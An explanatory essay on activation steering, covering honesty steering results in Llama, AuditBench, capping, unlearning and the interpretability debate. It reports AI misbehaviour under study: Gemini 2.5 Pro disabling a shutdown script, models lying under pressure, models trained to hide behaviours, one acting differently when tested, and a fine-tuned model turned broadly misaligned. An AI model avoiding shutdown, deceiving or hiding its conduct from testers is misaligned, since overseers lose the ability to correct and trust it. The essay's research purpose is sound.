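Steering a model while people use it requires more precision, because the side effects of steering reach every user. Experiments from 2026 tested whether steering towards honesty could work in deployment, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and had the model respond to each under an honest and a malicious system prompt. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for the two kinds of response. The classifier gave them a direction r for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest values of r·x.

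They compared three ways to use the direction. The first adds the same vector to every token. The second changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary, moving them to a fixed target on the honest side. The third, mirroring, changes the same tokens but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary. If the boundary is 0 and the target is 3, a token with a reading of −0.1 moves by 3.1 under the second method and by 0.2 under an exact reflection. A token at −4 moves by 7 under the second method and by 8 under an exact reflection.

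The table shows the results in Llama. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. In Among Us, a game of deception, the researchers steered only the two impostors, who have to lie to beat the crew. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's ordinary replies to the unsteered model's, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Method | Honesty on MASK | Games won by the crew | Ordinary replies preferred |
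|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 49% | 50% |
| Same vector for every token | 77.1% | not tested | 9% |
| Move to a target | 81.2% | 95% | about 9% |
| Mirroring | 75.5% | 80% | about 42% |

The target method was the most effective for honesty, but it was also one of the most damaging. In Llama, activations on ordinary tasks lie close to the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, even though the model isn't being dishonest. The target method moves all of these activations a long way, while mirroring hardly changes the ones near the boundary. The damage depends on the model and the trait. For example, the target method preserved general ability in Qwen3.6-27B.

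The researchers chose the two selective methods for Among Us to avoid mistaking clumsy play for honesty. But the target method damaged Llama's ordinary replies about as much as the unselective one did, so impostors playing badly may account for part of the increase to 95%. The 80% result for mirroring is better evidence that the impostors lost because they were honest.

The same direction also worked on models fine-tuned after it was made. In AuditBench, an investigating AI tries to uncover a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. Steering with the direction raised the discovery rate from 42–44% to 83–91%, while the rate with the benchmark's own honesty vector was 35–39%. This use is closer to testing a model before release than to correcting it during use, and the researchers are most confident about pre-release testing.

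Another test used a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Steering with the target method raised its honesty score on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the original model's score. But the share of misaligned replies fell only from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, compared with zero in the original model.

Other methods may work better than steering where they are available. When a malicious system prompt told Llama to deceive, steering raised its honesty score from about 23 to between 62 and 77 out of 100, but with an honest prompt the model scored about 93. A developer who controls the prompt should therefore change it first. *AxBench* and a recent evaluation of honesty both found prompting and fine-tuning more effective than steering. According to the 2026 experiments, much of that gap comes from poor example data and badly chosen layers, but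 the experiments mainly compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't settle which method is best.

Google DeepMind describes a case where changing the prompt was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The same change did not always work for some OpenAI coding models, so a prompt that fixes one model still needs to be tested on others.

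### Capping and deployed steering

Activation capping is a gentler form of clamping that intervenes only when a reading passes a limit. To stop the component along r from falling below c, one uses

x + max(c − r·x, 0) r

If the limit c is 3, capping raises a reading of 1 to 3 and leaves a reading of 5 unchanged, whereas clamping would lower the 5 to 3. Mirroring uses the same condition as capping but moves the activation past the limit instead of stopping there. Capping should therefore do less damage to ordinary text, as long as ordinary readings seldom pass the limit.

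One proposed use is to keep a chat model in its normal character. Google DeepMind describes a project led by Christina Lu in which the main direction of variation seemed to be an "assistant vector". The team then asked whether keeping this component high would make models more resistant to adversarial prompts and less sycophantic without reducing their abilities. Refusal vectors have had side effects, which is a reason to test this intervention on ordinary tasks as well as adversarial prompts. The assistant component may also be low for legitimate reasons, such as when a user asks the model to write a villain's dialogue.

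There is little public evidence of activation steering in a widely used product. The nearest case is Claude Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic announced it would sometimes modify queries and use steering, without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. Requests that trigger its classifiers now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch. Since "steering" can also refer to other ways of guiding a model, this isn't clear evidence that Anthropic changed activations in a public product.

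Whatever the method, a visible switch gives the developer one of the easiest ways to find off-target effects, because users who see it can recognise and report mistakes. If the steering is hidden, users who receive a weakened answer may instead conclude that the model is bad at the task.

### Removing a capability for good

An edit has to be most reliable when it is meant to remove something permanently. A vector used for testing only has to work on enough prompts to reveal a pattern, but an attacker can defeat a removal by finding a single prompt on which the edit fails. Blocking 99% of attempts to obtain some hazardous knowledge would be an excellent result in a laboratory test, but someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

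When a developer publishes a model's weights, steering at run time offers no protection, because anyone who runs the model can leave it out. An edit to the weights stays in place, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. Many unlearning methods only hide knowledge, and knowledge gradually returns after more localised edits. Both problems are therefore more serious in a published model than in a test.

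Hazardous biology is also harder to isolate than honesty. It is closely related to the ordinary biology that doctors and students need, so an edit can fail by removing too little or too much. Honesty is a broad tendency that affects many kinds of reply, and a small side effect, such as a change in how the model discusses cooking, may not matter much. Google DeepMind reports poor results from using SAEs for unlearning, despite considerable research on SAEs.

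A company that serves its own model can sometimes avoid the problem by using classifiers, which block access to the model's help without removing its knowledge. The classifiers on Fable 5 cover biology, cybersecurity and frontier model development. Classifiers can fail too, but the company can update them after a failure, and it doesn't need to know where in the model the knowledge is.

### Judging methods by results or by mechanism

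Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team switched to work it can check on concrete tasks. The paper recommends starting from a safety goal, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and choosing a "proxy task" that measures progress on current models. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, including prompts and steering vectors, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

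The team's best argument comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately and use fewer features. After six months, it still could not tell whether the SAEs were becoming a useful account of what a model represents. It learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment then became its leading example of a simple vector that helped with a real safety problem while researchers understood very little of the mechanism. Nanda (2025) makes the same case from the same example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

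OpenAI researcher Leo Gao presents the opposing view as his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if people don't know why a safety method works, they can't know when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a method to changing settings until broken software runs, a fix that can fail at the next update. Understanding the mechanism would help developers predict which changes will break a safeguard. It could also help them distinguish between models that behave the same way for different reasons, such as an honest model and one waiting for an opportunity to deceive.

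Gao also argues that mechanistic researchers can measure their progress. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, found in 2022, contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. More recent work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges that this comparison is weakened by the fact that the newer circuits come from models trained from scratch to be sparse. He also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far.

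One commenter on Gao's essay questions whether the goal is attainable, because answering a question about a network with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about settling for a strong but imperfect argument, but says that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make even this hard in practice. If researchers accept partial explanations, their work starts to resemble the pragmatic approach. Another commenter responds that mechanistic accounts may still last longer, because a model may learn to hide an internal warning sign once developers optimise against it, and a deeper account might make that harder.

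Other critics object to how the pragmatic approach judges success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods using a model's internals have extra overhead and must compete with simpler methods, so the research that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, thinks that calls for practical research will remain ambiguous until someone formally defines a "concrete task". In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objects that the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, seldom begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may sometimes produce larger breakthroughs and that some researchers should pursue it, but thinks too many already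 prefer it.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly supports both sides. Anthropic learned something useful about its model from a vector whose workings nobody had traced, but the main doubt about the result, whether the vector removed only suspicion or caution as well, is a question about mechanism. More controls can narrow down the answer without a full circuit, so the pragmatic position is reasonable for deciding whether a model needs further investigation. It is much weaker as support for a claim that a model will remain safe in untested situations. That claim requires some reason to expect the tested behaviour to continue, and neither approach can currently give a strong one for a large model.

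### Working conditions

A coarse intervention is easiest to justify when it is temporary. The evaluation-awareness vectors were added to Sonnet 4.5 only during the experiment, so any damage they did does not affect the version people use. By contrast, permanently removing the refusal direction from Gemma and Qwen made both models more optimistic about share prices, in a task that gave them nothing to refuse.

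The target behaviour should also be broad, with no similar behaviour that has to stay unchanged. One honesty direction worked against lies that came from instructions, a game and later fine-tuning. Steering against unnecessary refusals has a much narrower target, because the model must still refuse harmful requests that look similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, this steering halved safety under adversarial prompts.

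An intervention's failures have to be measurable, preferably by something other than the score used to tune it. The model trained on bad financial advice looked fully repaired on MASK, and only a separate measure showed that more than a fifth of its replies were still misaligned. Similarly, Opus 4.6 had almost stopped mentioning tests, but the activation oracle showed that it often still represented that it was being tested.

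Coarse methods are less reliable when someone is trying to defeat them. Anyone who knows how selective honesty steering works might find inputs that keep a dishonest reply on the honest side of the boundary, though the researchers leave this as an open question. A model hiding its intentions would also be an adversary. Steering can still produce useful leads in that case, but a result that shows no problem deserves the least trust there.

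Finally, the experiment needs equally strong control directions. The random features served as controls for the SAE directions in Sonnet 4.5, and the neutral sentence pairs did so for the prompt-based vectors in Opus 4.6. Without such controls, researchers can attribute an effect to a vector's meaning when the two have little to do with each other. In the past-tense test on Qwen, for example, a vector made for another task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector.

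Few real uses meet all these conditions. Testing before release comes closest, but the developer often can't measure whether all the suspicion is gone. Correction during use can meet them for a limited group of trusted users, but becomes harder to justify once the public can attack the model. Lasting removal fails the first condition by definition, and usually the second and fourth. When a use fails a condition, separate evidence can partly make up for it, as Anthropic's monitoring of real work did for Mythos Preview.
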